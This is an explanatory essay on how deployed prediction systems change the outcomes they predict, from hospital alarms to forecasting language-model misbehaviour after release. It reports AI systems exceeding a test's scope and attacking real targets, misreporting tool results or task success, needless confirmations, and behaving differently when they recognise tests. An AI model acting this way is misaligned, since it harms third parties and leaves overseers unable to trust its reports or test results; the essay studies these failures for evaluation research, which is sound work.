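Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, developed a general theory of this problem. They call a prediction performative if it influences the outcome it is meant to predict. In the first section, the distribution P was the same whichever model the developer chose. Here it depends on the model in use. Let θ stand for the model's parameters and D(θ) for the distribution of cases that results when people act on that model's predictions. The performative risk is the model's average loss on the distribution that it brings about:

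PR(θ) = E[ ℓ(Z; θ) ], where Z is a random case (an input and its outcome) from D(θ)

A model is performatively optimal if no other model has a lower performative risk. It is performatively stable if it does at least as well as any other model on the data that its own use produces, so retraining on those data returns the same model.

Perdomo and colleagues use a biased coin to show that the stable model and the optimal one can differ. The same arithmetic applies to a lender. Suppose 70 percent of applicants with a certain warning sign default at the ordinary interest rate. The lender charges more when the model forecasts a higher default rate, and every 10 points of forecast above 50 percent add 2 points to the actual default rate.

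A model trained on old records forecasts that 70 percent of these applicants will default. The lender uses the forecast to set interest rates, and 74 percent default. The retrained model forecasts 74 percent, and 74.8 percent default. After a few more rounds, the forecast and the default rate both settle at 75 percent, so this model is stable. Its average squared error is 0.188. A model that forecasts 83 percent has a slightly lower error, 0.183, although only 77 percent default. Its higher forecast leads to higher interest, which pushes more people into default and makes the outcomes more alike and easier to predict. Performative risk measures only prediction error, so the "optimal" model here harms borrowers more than the stable one.

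Perdomo and colleagues proved that repeated retraining converges to a single stable model if

ε < γ/β

Here ε is the most that the distribution can move when the parameters change by one unit, γ measures how sharply the loss curves upward around its minimum, and β measures how quickly the slope of the loss can change as the data or the parameters change. In words, the world has to respond weakly enough that each retraining changes the model less than the previous one did. Each retraining shrinks the distance to the stable model to at most εβ/γ of what it was. In the lender example, the distance shrinks to a fifth each time, from 5 points to 1 and then to 0.2.

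If people respond too strongly to predictions, retraining may never produce a stable model. Suppose all drivers avoid a road when the forecast chance of a jam is at least 50 percent, which leaves it clear, and otherwise all take it, which causes a jam. A model retrained each day on the previous day's traffic will alternate between forecasting a jam and a clear road, and will always be wrong. A constant forecast of 50 percent has the lowest performative risk, but it never matches the outcome either, because drivers always avoid the road and it stays clear.

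*The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) removes the condition on how the world responds by letting the developer use a random mixture of models. On the imaginary road, a forecaster could switch at random between 49 and 51 percent. Jams would then occur on about half the days, so the forecasts would be about right on average, but drivers would learn nothing from them. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) also distinguishes accuracy from usefulness. It shows how to find predictions that shape outcomes and still match them under any efficient test, then examines whether such predictions are valuable.

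Stability doesn't guarantee a low performative risk. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) gives an example in which retraining converges to the model with the highest performative risk. But Perdomo and colleagues show that, for suitable loss functions, the distance between stable and optimal models is at most proportional to ε, so if people hardly react to the predictions, retraining ends up close to the optimum.

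### When a good alarm looks bad

Hospital models often predict outcomes that doctors can prevent. Suppose an alarm flags 100 of 1,000 patients, and 60 of those 100 would get worse without extra treatment. Doctors give all 100 the extra treatment, which keeps 40 of the 60 from getting worse. Among the 900 patients the alarm doesn't flag, 15 get worse.

| | If nobody acts on the alerts | If doctors treat all flagged patients |
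|---|---|---|
| Flagged patients who get worse | 60 of 100 | 20 of 100 |
| Other patients who get worse | 15 of 900 | 15 of 900 |
| Share of alerts that look correct | 60 percent | 20 percent |
| Apparent sensitivity | 80 percent | 57 percent |

The alarm has cut the number of patients who get worse from 75 to 35, but someone who compares its alerts with the recorded outcomes will conclude that four out of five were false. The alarm would look more accurate if doctors paid less attention to it. If they had ignored half of the alerts, treatment might have saved only 20 patients instead of 40, and 40 alerts would look correct instead of 20.

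Ansari, Baur and Admon (2026), in *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools*, simulated this effect with a published model that uses hospital records. They took untreated patients whom the model had flagged, assumed that doctors treated some of them, and changed some of the bad outcomes to good ones. The AUC fell substantially as treatment became more frequent and more effective, although the model's predictions had not changed. In another simulation, alerts raised the share of patients treated by 16 percentage points, and the share of alerts that looked correct was about 65 percent below its true value. A hospital that relied on these figures might retrain or abandon a model that was saving patients.

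The same effect makes evidence from deployed models harder to interpret. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2023) suggests that it is another possible explanation for low performance scores like the one Epic's first sepsis model got at Michigan. That explanation works only if doctors acted on the model's predictions and prevented some of the sepsis. It also can't explain why the model failed to flag some patients who did develop sepsis.

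### When a harmful model looks accurate

A prediction can also help bring about the outcome it forecasts. Van Amsterdam and colleagues describe a hypothetical hospital that gives radiotherapy to all patients with end-stage cancer. The treatment has side effects, so the hospital decides to reserve it for those likely to live longest. A model predicts six-month survival from how fast the tumour is growing, and correctly predicts that patients with fast-growing tumours are less likely to survive. The hospital stops treating these patients, even though they were the ones who benefited, because fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy.

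Some invented numbers show what a later evaluation would find.

| Patients alive after six months | Everyone treated | Only slow-growing tumours treated |
|---|---|---|
| 100 with slow-growing tumours | 60 | 60 |
| 100 with fast-growing tumours | 40 | 20 |
| AUC of the model | 0.60 | 0.71 |

In a hypothetical hospital, doctors withhold treatment from patients with fast-growing tumours because a model predicts that they will die sooner. Twenty more patients die within six months as a result, which makes the model's prediction more accurate than it was before release. Real doctors also use predictions this way. The Manchester score for small cell lung cancer, for instance, is meant to spare patients with a poor outlook from treatment that doctors expect to be futile.

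Van Amsterdam and colleagues worked out when this happens in a simple setting with two groups of patients. The hospital previously treated either everyone or no one, and it now treats only the group whose score is above a threshold. Whether a higher AUC is a good sign depends on the old policy and on which group the hospital now treats.

| Who gets treatment now | Who got it before | If AUC rises, the change was | If AUC falls, the change was |
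|---|---|---|---|
| High-risk patients | No one | Harmful | Beneficial |
| High-risk patients | Everyone | Beneficial | Harmful |
| Patients with a good outlook | No one | Beneficial | Harmful |
| Patients with a good outlook | Everyone | Harmful | Beneficial |

These conditions do not include the model's accuracy on historical data, so a model can score well on held-out data and pass external validation but still cause harm. In the paper's numerical experiments, harmful policies sometimes raised the AUC by more than 0.1, even when the treatments helped patients on average.

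They also proved that if a model is well calibrated, meaning its predicted risks match actual frequencies, both on the historical data and after release, then using it has not changed any outcomes. Either each group gets the same treatment as before, or the changes in treatment made no difference. For example, if a new treatment reduces a group's risk from 60 to 20 percent, a model that correctly predicted 60 percent is now wrong. A hospital that wants an alarm to prevent deaths should therefore expect the alarm's predicted risks to become too high.

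Real hospitals already treat some patients and not others, and models use many inputs, so the table alone isn't enough to judge a practical case. But it does show that people can't tell a helpful model from a harmful one by monitoring accuracy after release unless they also know how treatment changed.

### Retraining on data that earlier models changed

When a model is retrained, the new data include outcomes that its predictions helped change. In the alarm example, the new data contain 100 patients with warning signs, of whom only 20 got worse. A model trained on these data will estimate such patients' risk at 20 percent instead of 60. If the hospital sends alerts only above 30 percent, these patients will no longer trigger alerts, doctors will stop giving the extra treatment, and 60 in 100 will get worse. The next retraining will restore the alerts, and the cycle will repeat, much as it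 did on the imaginary road.

Researchers simulated such effects with data from 130,000 intensive-care admissions, according to ACP Internist's *AI predictive models shown to be potentially unreliable over time* (2023). The models predicted death or acute kidney injury in the first five days.

- A model that predicts deaths lost 9 to 39 percent of its specificity after one retraining on data from a period when it was in use.
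- A new model for predicting deaths lost 8 to 15 percent of its specificity when a kidney-injury model had already been in use.
- When a hospital introduced both models at once, each reduced the other's effective accuracy by 1 to 28 percent.

The last two results mean that installing a second model can disrupt a hospital's existing one, even if the hospital never retrains it. In the University of Michigan IHPI release *What's the impact of predictive AI in the health care setting?*, one of the researchers calls this "a model-eat-model world". The size of the losses depends on the simulation's assumptions about how doctors respond, so the percentages are not forecasts for any particular hospital.

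The problem already exists outside simulations. Scotland's SPARRA score predicts emergency hospital admissions. *Development and assessment of a machine learning tool for predicting emergency admission* notes that while developers were preparing the fourth version, family doctors could already see the third and might act on it. If a doctor prevents an admission, the patient's record makes the warning signs look less dangerous than they were.

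The intensive-care researchers recommend recording when and how predictions influence treatment, because most proposed corrections need that information. They also advise developers to simulate their plan for updating a model at each site before using that plan there.

### The people who use the system

The effect of a system also depends on what its users can do with it. Google's screening system for diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease that can cause blindness, detected signs of the disease with more than 90 percent accuracy in the laboratory. Thailand had about 4.5 million patients to screen and 200 retina specialists, and patients could wait up to 10 weeks for a result. The system was meant to give them a result in less than 10 minutes, according to MIT Technology Review's *Google’s medical AI was super accurate in a lab*.

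For *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics* (Beede, Baylor and colleagues, 2020), a Google team visited 11 Thai clinics over eight months to watch nurses use the system. The team found that the system required better images than the clinics could reliably provide. Nurses were photographing dozens of patients an hour, often in poor light, and the system rejected more than a fifth of the images. If it had been right about 90 percent of the rest, it would have given a correct answer for fewer than 72 of every 100 photographs.

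The designers had added the rejection rule to keep the system's answers accurate, but it created extra work in the clinics. Patients with rejected images had to see a specialist at another clinic on another day, even when the nurse saw no sign of disease. Nurses spent time retaking or editing photographs. Each image took 60 to 90 seconds to upload, according to Engadget's *Google admits its diabetic blindness AI fell short in real-life tests*, and one nurse reported screening only 10 patients in the first two hours of a day.

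Beede (2020) explains in *Healthcare AI systems that put people at the center* that the team responded by changing the procedure so that eye specialists reviewed rejected images together with the patient's records, instead of every such patient being referred automatically. The system also helped nurses immediately refer patients with clear signs of disease.

The model read usable photographs well. *Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning* (Raumviboonsuk, Nganthavee and colleagues, 2022) tested it on 7,651 patients at nine Thai primary care sites between December 2018 and March 2020. For sight-threatening disease, its accuracy was 94.7 percent, compared with 93.5 percent for the regional specialists who checked the same images. It found 91.4 percent of these cases, and the specialists found 84.8 percent. The study excluded patients whose eyes staff could not photograph,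 so these figures leave out some of the difficulty the nurses had. Together, the two studies suggest that the laboratory result was a fair guide to how well the model would read Thai patients' photographs, but did not predict problems with lighting, internet connections or the cost of a referral.

Language models add another source of error because users decide what to tell them. Science News' *Real-world medical questions stump AI chatbots* describes a study in which chatbots working alone identified medical problems with 95 percent accuracy. Volunteers who asked the chatbots for help did worse than people using a Google search, which the article attributes to how the volunteers prompted them. Newer models may be better at asking for missing details, but a test that supplies a complete description can't show whether they are.

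### How to measure the effect

A randomised trial can measure how using the system changes patients' outcomes, which old records cannot show. Van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend a cluster randomised trial, in which researchers randomly choose which doctors or wards get the system and compare the outcomes of all their patients. The comparison covers everything people do with the system, including ignoring it. In the alarm example, about 75 in 1,000 patients would get worse on wards without the alarm, and 35 in 1,000 on wards with it. If the alarm also ran on the wards not using it, with its alerts hidden from staff, 60 percent of those alerts would be correct.

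*Strategies for Embedding Prediction Models in Clinical Decision‑Making Workflows*, a review of deployed models, found only a handful of such trials. Many studies instead compared outcomes before and after a model was installed, so other changes in care could explain any difference. The review also cites evidence that many AI early warning systems do not reduce deaths and that some may lengthen stays in intensive care.

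Cost is one likely reason, since detecting a fall in the death rate from 10 to 9 percent with 80 percent power takes about 27,000 patients, and more if patients on the same ward tend to have similar outcomes. Ansari and colleagues also point out that withholding alerts becomes harder to justify once doctors rely on them. A trial can take place before full release, but it still involves using the system on some patients.

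When a trial isn't possible, researchers can try to calculate what would have happened without the system. Ansari and colleagues estimate how much the treatment changes the outcome, then use the change in treatment rates to work out the system's total effect. The corrected share of correct alerts is

observed share − (change in the overall rate of bad outcomes) / (share of patients flagged)

In the example, bad outcomes fell by 40 per 1,000 patients and the alarm flagged 100 per 1,000. The corrected share is 0.20 + 0.04/0.10 = 0.60, which matches the true value. The researchers' estimates stayed close to the true values in simulations, even when another new test had also changed how doctors treated patients.

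The result is only as accurate as the estimate of the treatment's effect. If the treatment saves 40 of every 100 flagged patients but the estimate is 30, the corrected share will be 50 percent instead of 60. Doctors tend to treat sicker patients, which can make a good treatment look useless, and nobody can prove that the data include every reason for a doctor's decision. The method also assumes that the system affects treatment only through its alerts and makes one prediction per patient.

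Developers can also change what the model predicts. Van Amsterdam and colleagues suggest estimating each patient's outcome with treatment and without it. In the radiotherapy example, such a model would show that treatment saves 20 of every 100 patients with fast-growing tumours and none with slow-growing ones, so the hospital would treat the first group. If the hospital had always treated everyone, it could not get these estimates from its own records and would need a trial or data from untreated patients elsewhere.

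Many predictions don't affect what they predict. A forecast of rain doesn't change whether it rains, and a model that reads a scan doesn't change whether the patient already has cancer. D(θ) is then the same for every model, and Perdomo and colleagues note that the stable model, the optimal model and the one from ordinary training are also the same. A held-out test needs no correction for performative effects, though users may still cause problems, as in the Thai clinics.

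If each patient's treatment affects only that patient, the share of alerts that look correct is off by at most the share of flagged patients whose treatment changed because of the alert. An alarm that changes treatment for 5 in 100 flagged patients can therefore distort that figure by at most 5 percentage points. If an alarm changes treatment for most flagged patients, the figure is of little use without a trial or a credible estimate of what the treatment does.

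## Forecasting how a language model will behave after release

A sepsis alarm does one task, and its developers know its inputs and possible outputs. A language model takes any text and replies with text. People use the same model for help with tax forms, homework, break-ups and computer programs, and nobody can list all the uses before release. Even the same question can get different replies, because the model normally chooses each word partly at random.

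Many language models can also use tools, such as a web browser or a program that runs code. A model with tools can change things outside the test, whereas a classifier's wrong answer has no effect until somebody acts on it. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, was testing how well Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 could retrieve protected data from a simulated network, and had left the model's internet access on. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the scope of the test in nine of 43 runs, and its actions affected real people and organisations.

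Language models can also recognise some tests. In the second *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) concluded that reliable safety testing before release had become harder, because models now more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in the tests. A dangerous ability could therefore go unnoticed until after release. In *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, Marius Hobbhahn (2025) of the safety group Apollo Research described how quickly test awareness was changing. He reported rates of 1 to 2 percent for Claude Sonnet 3.7 and 20.6 percent for some experimental models.

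Most safety tests are a poor guide to how often a model will fail after release, because developers write or collect the test prompts to provoke bad replies. GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.4, two of the models behind OpenAI's ChatGPT, looked equally safe on such prompts about sexual content, giving unsafe replies to 6.6 and 6.7 percent of them. In real use, GPT-5.1 produced unsafe sexual content in 53 of every 100,000 replies and GPT-5.4 in 110.

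### How a deployment simulation works

Those rates come from *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026), the most thorough attempt so far to forecast a language model's behaviour and then check the forecast. The researchers, all at OpenAI, start from real conversations instead of hard prompts.

1. They pick user messages at random from recent conversations with the model now in use. They keep each conversation up to that message and delete the rest.
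2. The new model writes the next reply, in conditions as close as possible to those of the real product.
3. An automated audit searches the new replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has been tracking.
4. For each kind of misbehaviour on the updated list, another language model, the grader, reads the replies under fixed instructions and marks those that show it. The share it marks is the forecast.
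5. After release, the same grader reads real replies from the new model, and the researchers compare the two rates.

A large random sample contains the uses in roughly their real proportions, so nobody has to list them in advance. OpenAI announced in June, in *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), that it had begun using the method in its safety reviews. By December, OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) listed it beside fixed sets of tests, monitoring and adversarial auditing.

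The study used about 1.3 million conversations with four models, from GPT-5 in August 2025 to GPT-5.4 in March 2026. It tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour. Eleven were disallowed content, such as hate or help with violent crime, and most of the other nine were forms of dishonesty, such as falsely claiming to have finished a task. The conversations came only from users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. The researchers left out business customers, temporary chats and conversations with attached files, so the forecasts do not cover them.

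The method also simulates only one reply. If a new model is friendlier than the old one, people may confide in it more over the next ten messages, and the old conversations will not contain those messages. In preliminary tests, simulating several turns did not meaningfully improve the estimates.

Using the same grader before and after release makes the comparison fair, but it can hide the grader's mistakes. If the grader misses half of all cases both times, the forecast will look accurate even though the true rate is twice as high as either figure. Williams and colleagues checked their graders in earlier work but accept that the graders may be imperfect.

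### How good the forecasts were

The easiest thing to forecast is whether a misbehaviour will become more or less common. Williams and colleagues compared their simulation with hard prompts for nine kinds of disallowed content over three releases, which gave 27 cases. Of the 13 cases where the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation got the direction right in 12 (92 percent) and the hard prompts in seven (54 percent). Across all 27 cases, the simulation was right in 20 and the hard prompts in 16.

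The two methods gave different results in only five of the 13 cases, and three of those concerned extremism. None of the models had failed any hard prompts on that subject, so the hard prompts predicted no change each time, and those predictions counted as wrong. Without extremism, the simulation was still ahead, with nine of ten cases right against seven for the hard prompts. Some of its overall lead, 92 percent against 54, therefore came from hard prompts that had become too easy.

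The researchers also compared the forecast rates with the real ones. Over three releases and 20 kinds of misbehaviour, the two had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. This is less impressive than it sounds, because some misbehaviours are a hundred times as common as others and stay that way from one model to the next, so repeating the previous model's rates also gives a high correlation. For GPT-5.4, the published figures give a correlation of about 0.88 for the simulation and 0.87 for the rates of its predecessor, GPT-5.2.

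| Replies marked by the grader, per 100,000 | GPT-5.2 in use | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misstating or inventing tool results | 65 | 198 | 207 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45 | 23 | 18 |
| Hate | 18 | 25 | 39 |
| Harassment | 56 | 37 | 63 |
| Stating things its own reasoning says are untrue | 268 | 127 | 322 |
| Using the browser as a calculator while appearing to search | 11 | 1.7 | 35 |

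The simulation correctly predicted that GPT-5.4 would misreport tool results three times as often as GPT-5.2. But it also predicted that "calculator hacking", the last row of the table, would nearly disappear, and the behaviour was 21 times as common as forecast (35.2 against 1.7 per 100,000). A forecast of no change in calculator hacking would have been wrong by a factor of about three. For disallowed content, the simulation also erred mostly in the dangerous direction, underestimating eight of the 11 kinds.

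Williams and colleagues had committed themselves in advance to a test of whether the simulation beats the assumption that nothing changes. If the grader marks K of N real replies and the forecast rate is p, the forecast's score is

−[ K ln p + (N − K) ln(1 − p) ] / N

The score measures how surprising the real count would be if the forecast were right, so lower is better. The simulation had the better score for 11 of the 20 kinds of misbehaviour, but its average was no better (p = 0.66, so chance alone would often produce a result at least this good). The average gives most weight to large misses on common behaviours. With only the untrue statements left out, the simulation would have had the better average.

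The simulation did better when a misbehaviour's rate changed more, which is when a forecast is most useful. It predicted the new rate better than the old rate did for eight of the 11 misbehaviours whose rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but for only three of the nine that changed less. A developer doesn't know before release which group a misbehaviour belongs to, so a sensible developer would look at both the forecast and the old rate, and investigate wherever they differ widely.

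Some of the GPT-5.4 forecasts were also made after its release. The researchers filed a first set before the release, on March 6, 2026, but it did not beat either rival by a statistically significant margin. They then made the simulation more realistic and filed new forecasts on April 20, the day before they first looked at the results. They then found two errors in the comparison figures, and correcting them made the simulation look worse. Its remaining advantage over hard prompts in predicting rates has a p-value of 0.047, and the researchers advise against treating that as confirmation. They published all three versions, so outsiders can see how much the result depends on such choices.

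### What caused the errors

A forecast can be wrong because the simulation differed from the real product or because people used the new model differently from the old one. To separate the two, Williams and colleagues also ran GPT-5.4 in the simulation on conversations from its own time in use. Let A be the forecast rate (new model, old conversations), B the rate in this extra run (new model, new conversations) and C the real rate. Then

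A/C = (A/B) × (B/C)

A and B come from the same model in the same simulation, so A/B measures the effect of the change in conversations. B/C measures how faithful the simulation was, since B and C share the same model and period of use. The two errors can partly cancel if one makes the forecast too high and the other makes it too low.

Most of the largest errors came from the simulation. If it had been perfectly faithful, the worst forecast would have been wrong by a factor of only about 2.5. The forecast for calculator hacking was wrong by a factor of 21, so changed conversations account for a factor of at most 2.5 and the simulation for a factor of at least eight. The researchers suspect that the software that generated the simulated replies worked differently from the product's software, and they have since changed it.

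This is encouraging, because engineers can fix a simulation but can't stop people from changing their habits. But the evidence covers only successive versions of one model family over about seven months. A release that lets the model book flights or run a user's computer would lead to kinds of conversations that the old records don't contain.

Usage also changes while a single model is in service. The rate of a typical misbehaviour varied more during one model's time in use than between that model and the next. Some of this variation may come from changes OpenAI made to the product during that time. Williams and colleagues drew their conversations from a long period, and now think the most recent ones would have given better forecasts.

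A forecast of known misbehaviours doesn't cover unknown ones, which the audit in step 3 is meant to find. Calculator hacking was new in GPT-5.1, and nobody was looking for it. When the researchers later ran the audit on a simulation of that release, it found the behaviour. That is one success, in hindsight, with a fairly common problem. For GPT-5.4, the audit found nothing new in about 700,000 real conversations. If the audit detects anything that appears at least ten times, it would miss a misbehaviour that occurs once in 35,000 replies only 0.5 percent of the time, because that misbehaviour would appear about 20 times on average. The clean result is therefore good evidence against new problems at least that common, but not against rarer ones.

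### Simulating a model that uses tools

A developer can simulate a chat from the text of the conversation alone. A session in which a model edits programs is harder to simulate, because the model may call its tools hundreds of times, and each result depends on files and services that have changed since the original session. Letting an unreleased model act on the live systems would risk causing the harm that the test is meant to predict.

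Williams and colleagues instead had another language model simulate each tool's results. They tried this on about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI employees. The simulator had access to the original session, a copy of the code from that time, a database of earlier tool results, and network services that it could read but not change.

To test how realistic the simulation was, a language model judge compared one real and one simulated continuation of the same session and chose which it thought was real. It chose the simulated one 11.6 percent of the time without these aids and 49.5 percent of the time with all of them, about what guessing would give. However, the judge and the tool simulator were both GPT-5.4, and a different judge might notice things that this one missed. The original session also helps less when the new model approaches the task differently, and new behaviour is what the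 developer most wants to see.

### Public conversations as a substitute

Only a company with many users has conversations like these. Outside testers could instead use WildChat, a public collection of chats from 2023 and 2024. Researchers collected them by offering people free access to older ChatGPT models in return for permission to publish the chats. Williams and colleagues repeated their forecasts for three models, using 100,000 WildChat conversations for each.

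The forecasts were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for forecasts based on OpenAI's own recent data. Forecasts based on WildChat correctly identified which of two models would misbehave more 63.9 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. Outsiders usually can't read a model's full reasoning either. Without it, the average error for the dishonest behaviours rose from a factor of 2.5 to 3.1, a difference that could be due to chance.

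An outside auditor could use this to tell common problems from rare ones, but would often be wrong about which of two similar models is safer. WildChat may also suit OpenAI's models better than other companies', because its users were talking to ChatGPT.

Public data on coding agents is also beginning to appear. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) examined 8,600 real coding sessions, some from the public dataset SWE-chat. In around 2 percent, the agent seriously misrepresented its success, for example by reporting that it had converted a set of tests when it had deleted one of them. This rate describes models already in use and is not a forecast. To rerun such sessions with a new model, a tester would also need the code and the tool results.

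### Failures too rare to sample

Suppose a model fails catastrophically once in 10 million conversations. The chance that a simulation of a million conversations contains at least one such failure is

1 − (1 − 1/10,000,000)^1,000,000 ≈ 1 − e^(−0.1) ≈ 9.5 percent

By the rule of three described earlier, the developer would need about 30 million test conversations to be likely to see a failure that occurs once in 10 million. A service that handles 100 million conversations a day would have about ten such failures every day. If the grader wrongly flags one harmless reply in 100,000, a million test conversations will produce about ten false alarms and probably no real failure, so people have to check each flagged reply.

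*Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) points out that the expected number of failures is the number of queries times the failure probability. Two models with similar benchmark scores can differ tenfold in that probability, so the paper samples many replies to each prompt, with 90 prompts and 9,000 replies per model. If a prompt draws a bad reply one time in 50, a single try will miss it 98 percent of the time, while 100 tries will miss it about 13 percent of the time. The estimate depends on what the tester counts as a failure, and it applies to real use only if the prompts resemble what people type.

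Repetition is still hopeless for the rarest outputs. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) is about probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. It describes splitting the road to a rare event into stages:

P(event) = P(stage 1) × P(stage 2, given stage 1) × P(stage 3, given stage 2) × …

If a rare event requires passing eight stages, each with a one-in-ten chance once the previous stage is passed, its overall chance is one in 100 million. A tester who takes 1,000 samples at each stage will see about 100 successes at each. In ideal conditions, those 8,000 samples estimate the event's probability as precisely as more than a billion ordinary samples would. The tester needs a score for how close a reply has come to the event, and a bad score makes the method inefficient or misleading.

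Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, apply a similar idea to partly written replies. At intervals, their method uses the model's internal activity to predict which unfinished replies are most likely to end in the failure, and shifts its effort towards them. The replies still come from the original model, and the estimates were more efficient and reliable than those from direct sampling.

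These methods estimate how likely a failure is on the tester's queries. After release, people will send far more queries, and some will be more dangerous than any in the test. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) extrapolate from a small set of queries to one orders of magnitude larger. They estimate the probability of the bad behaviour for each test query and look at how the highest of these probabilities grow as the number of queries increases.

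For example, suppose that among 1,000 test queries, one in 10 has at least a one-in-a-million chance of producing the bad reply, one in 100 has at least a one-in-100,000 chance, and one in 1,000 has at least a one-in-10,000 chance. The tester will probably never see the bad reply. But if the pattern continues, one query in a million has at least a one-in-ten chance of producing it, and a service with millions of queries a day will receive such queries daily.

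In this example, more than half of all the bad replies would come from queries more extreme than any in the sample. The forecast therefore depends on the pattern continuing beyond the sample, as the reliability growth curves for aircraft software did. It is easier to check than those curves were, because a tester can forecast from 1,000 queries and then run 100,000. The developer can check forecasts for larger numbers of queries only once the model is in use.

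All these methods also require someone to specify the failure first. As a related remedy for their simulation, Williams and colleagues suggest oversampling risky conversations and then correcting for the oversampling, as testers of driverless cars do with emergency stops. They add that this would not reveal a failure that only a new feature makes possible.

### Tests that a model can recognise

If a model behaves differently when it detects a test, even many trials will give the wrong rate for its behaviour after release. Williams and colleagues studied how recognisable tests are by comparing several ordinary tests of GPT-5.2 with its real conversations on three measures of evaluation awareness.

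| Share of cases | Ordinary tests | Real use |
|---|---|---|
| A separate copy of the model, asked directly, labels the transcript a test | 98.9 to 100% | 5.4% |
| The model's reasoning refers to how people oversee or grade it | 0.8 to 76% | 0.12% |
| The model's reasoning states that it is in a safety test | 1.2 to 26.8% (safety tests only) | 0.018% |

The first row shows that tests are easy to tell from real use, often because they look like exam questions or require a file with a telltale name. It doesn't show that the model was thinking about the difference while it worked. The other rows come closer to showing that, and their figures are lower and vary widely from test to test. Many of the real conversations that the detector mislabelled came from people trying out the model or doing homework.

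AISI found a much higher rate in a newer model, Claude Mythos 5.2. In one test before its release, the model considered whether it was being evaluated in 96 percent of runs, according to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report. The figure comes from research that AISI published in December as *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). A model can consider whether it is being evaluated without concluding that it is, and testers cannot tell from either thought what it would otherwise have done.

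A short calculation shows what else the tester has to know. Let a be the share of cases in which the model believes it is in a test, and let r be its rate of misbehaviour. If the cases are otherwise alike,

r(in use) − r(in test) = [ a(in test) − a(in use) ] × [ r(when unaware) − r(when aware) ]

Suppose a model classifies a conversation as a test in 90 percent of tests and 5 percent of real conversations, and misbehaves 0.2 percent of the time when it does so and 1 percent of the time when it does not. Its rate of misbehaviour will be 0.28 percent in tests and 0.96 percent in use. If the model behaves the same either way, the test result will be accurate however often the model recognises the test. The test will overstate the rate in use if the model behaves worse when it classifies a conversation as a test.

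Deployment simulation reduces the first bracket. In simulated conversations, all three measures of awareness were within a factor of 2.6 of their rates in real use, because the prompts were real. The method works for common behaviour, but ordinary conversations almost never give a model a chance to steal a password. A developer who wants to know what the model would do with that chance has to stage it, and the model may recognise the staged situation as a test. The second bracket matters most for such tests.

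Experiments disagree on how much a model's behaviour changes when it thinks it is being tested. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, a post on the online forum LessWrong, peralice (2026) reports adding one line to a task that tempts models to cheat, telling them that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 then cheated in 7 percent of runs, down from 34 percent. Its predecessor, Fable 5.1, hardly changed, going from 57 to 53 percent. The work covered one task and took a few days, and peralice calls the results very tentative, but a drop as large as Fable 5.2's is hard to attribute to chance. Hobbhahn describes a similar effect, in which reducing a model's awareness of testing increased covert misbehaviour and increasing that awareness reduced it.

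Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, found a gap in the opposite direction. All six models they studied handled warnings, restrictions and obstacles during long tasks worse in safety tests than in comparable real situations. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it the test's purpose raised its score a great deal if the stated purpose was right and lowered it a great deal if it was wrong. The gaps between tests and real situations were largest for the models that most often stated a wrong purpose themselves. For example, a model that mistakes a safety test for a test of persistence may push past a warning that it would heed in real work.

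A high rate of test awareness is a reason to distrust a test score, but it does not show whether the score is too high or too low. Developers could measure the direction of the error and publish it. Anthropic reported that in 43 percent of its audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, the model's internal activity linked awareness of a test to a choice the model made. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) objects that the company gave little or no estimate of whether this awareness made the choices better or worse, or by how much.

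Good and bad behaviour also deserve different weight when a model has recognised that it is being tested. The model may be behaving well only because of the test. But Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour in UK AISI's July 2026 Security Incident*, argue that bad behaviour should not be excused on the grounds that the model thought nobody could get hurt. In their reruns of the July test, as in the original, Mythos 5 often reasoned on invalid grounds that its targets were simulated. The targets in the original test were real. The model also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that attacking would harm real people.

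## Staged release, monitoring and the law

A developer can often justify telling buyers and regulators that a system's failure rate stays below a stated limit under specified conditions, provided that something detects when the system leaves those conditions. Telling them simply that the system is safe would claim too much, because nobody could test it fully before release.

### Guarantees with conditions

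Bensalem, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems*, write such a guarantee as

P( failure rate ≤ p ) > 1 − α

Here p is the limit and α is the accepted chance that the claim is wrong. The claim, like the error ceiling in the first section, holds only for cases drawn from the stated distribution. They argue that a trained model can't support this guarantee alone, because its failures are too easy to find and its surroundings are too unpredictable. They suggest pairing it with a runtime monitor, a program that checks each input during use and decides whether to accept the model's answer.

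Bensalem and colleagues propose a monitor that groups past cases by how the network represents them internally and draws a box around each group. The monitor accepts the model's answer for a new case if it falls in a box where the model behaved well, and rejects the answer if it falls in a box where the model behaved badly. From past cases, a developer can estimate how often a box's verdict is wrong and how many future cases will fall inside any box. They left it to later work to combine these two estimates into one guarantee.

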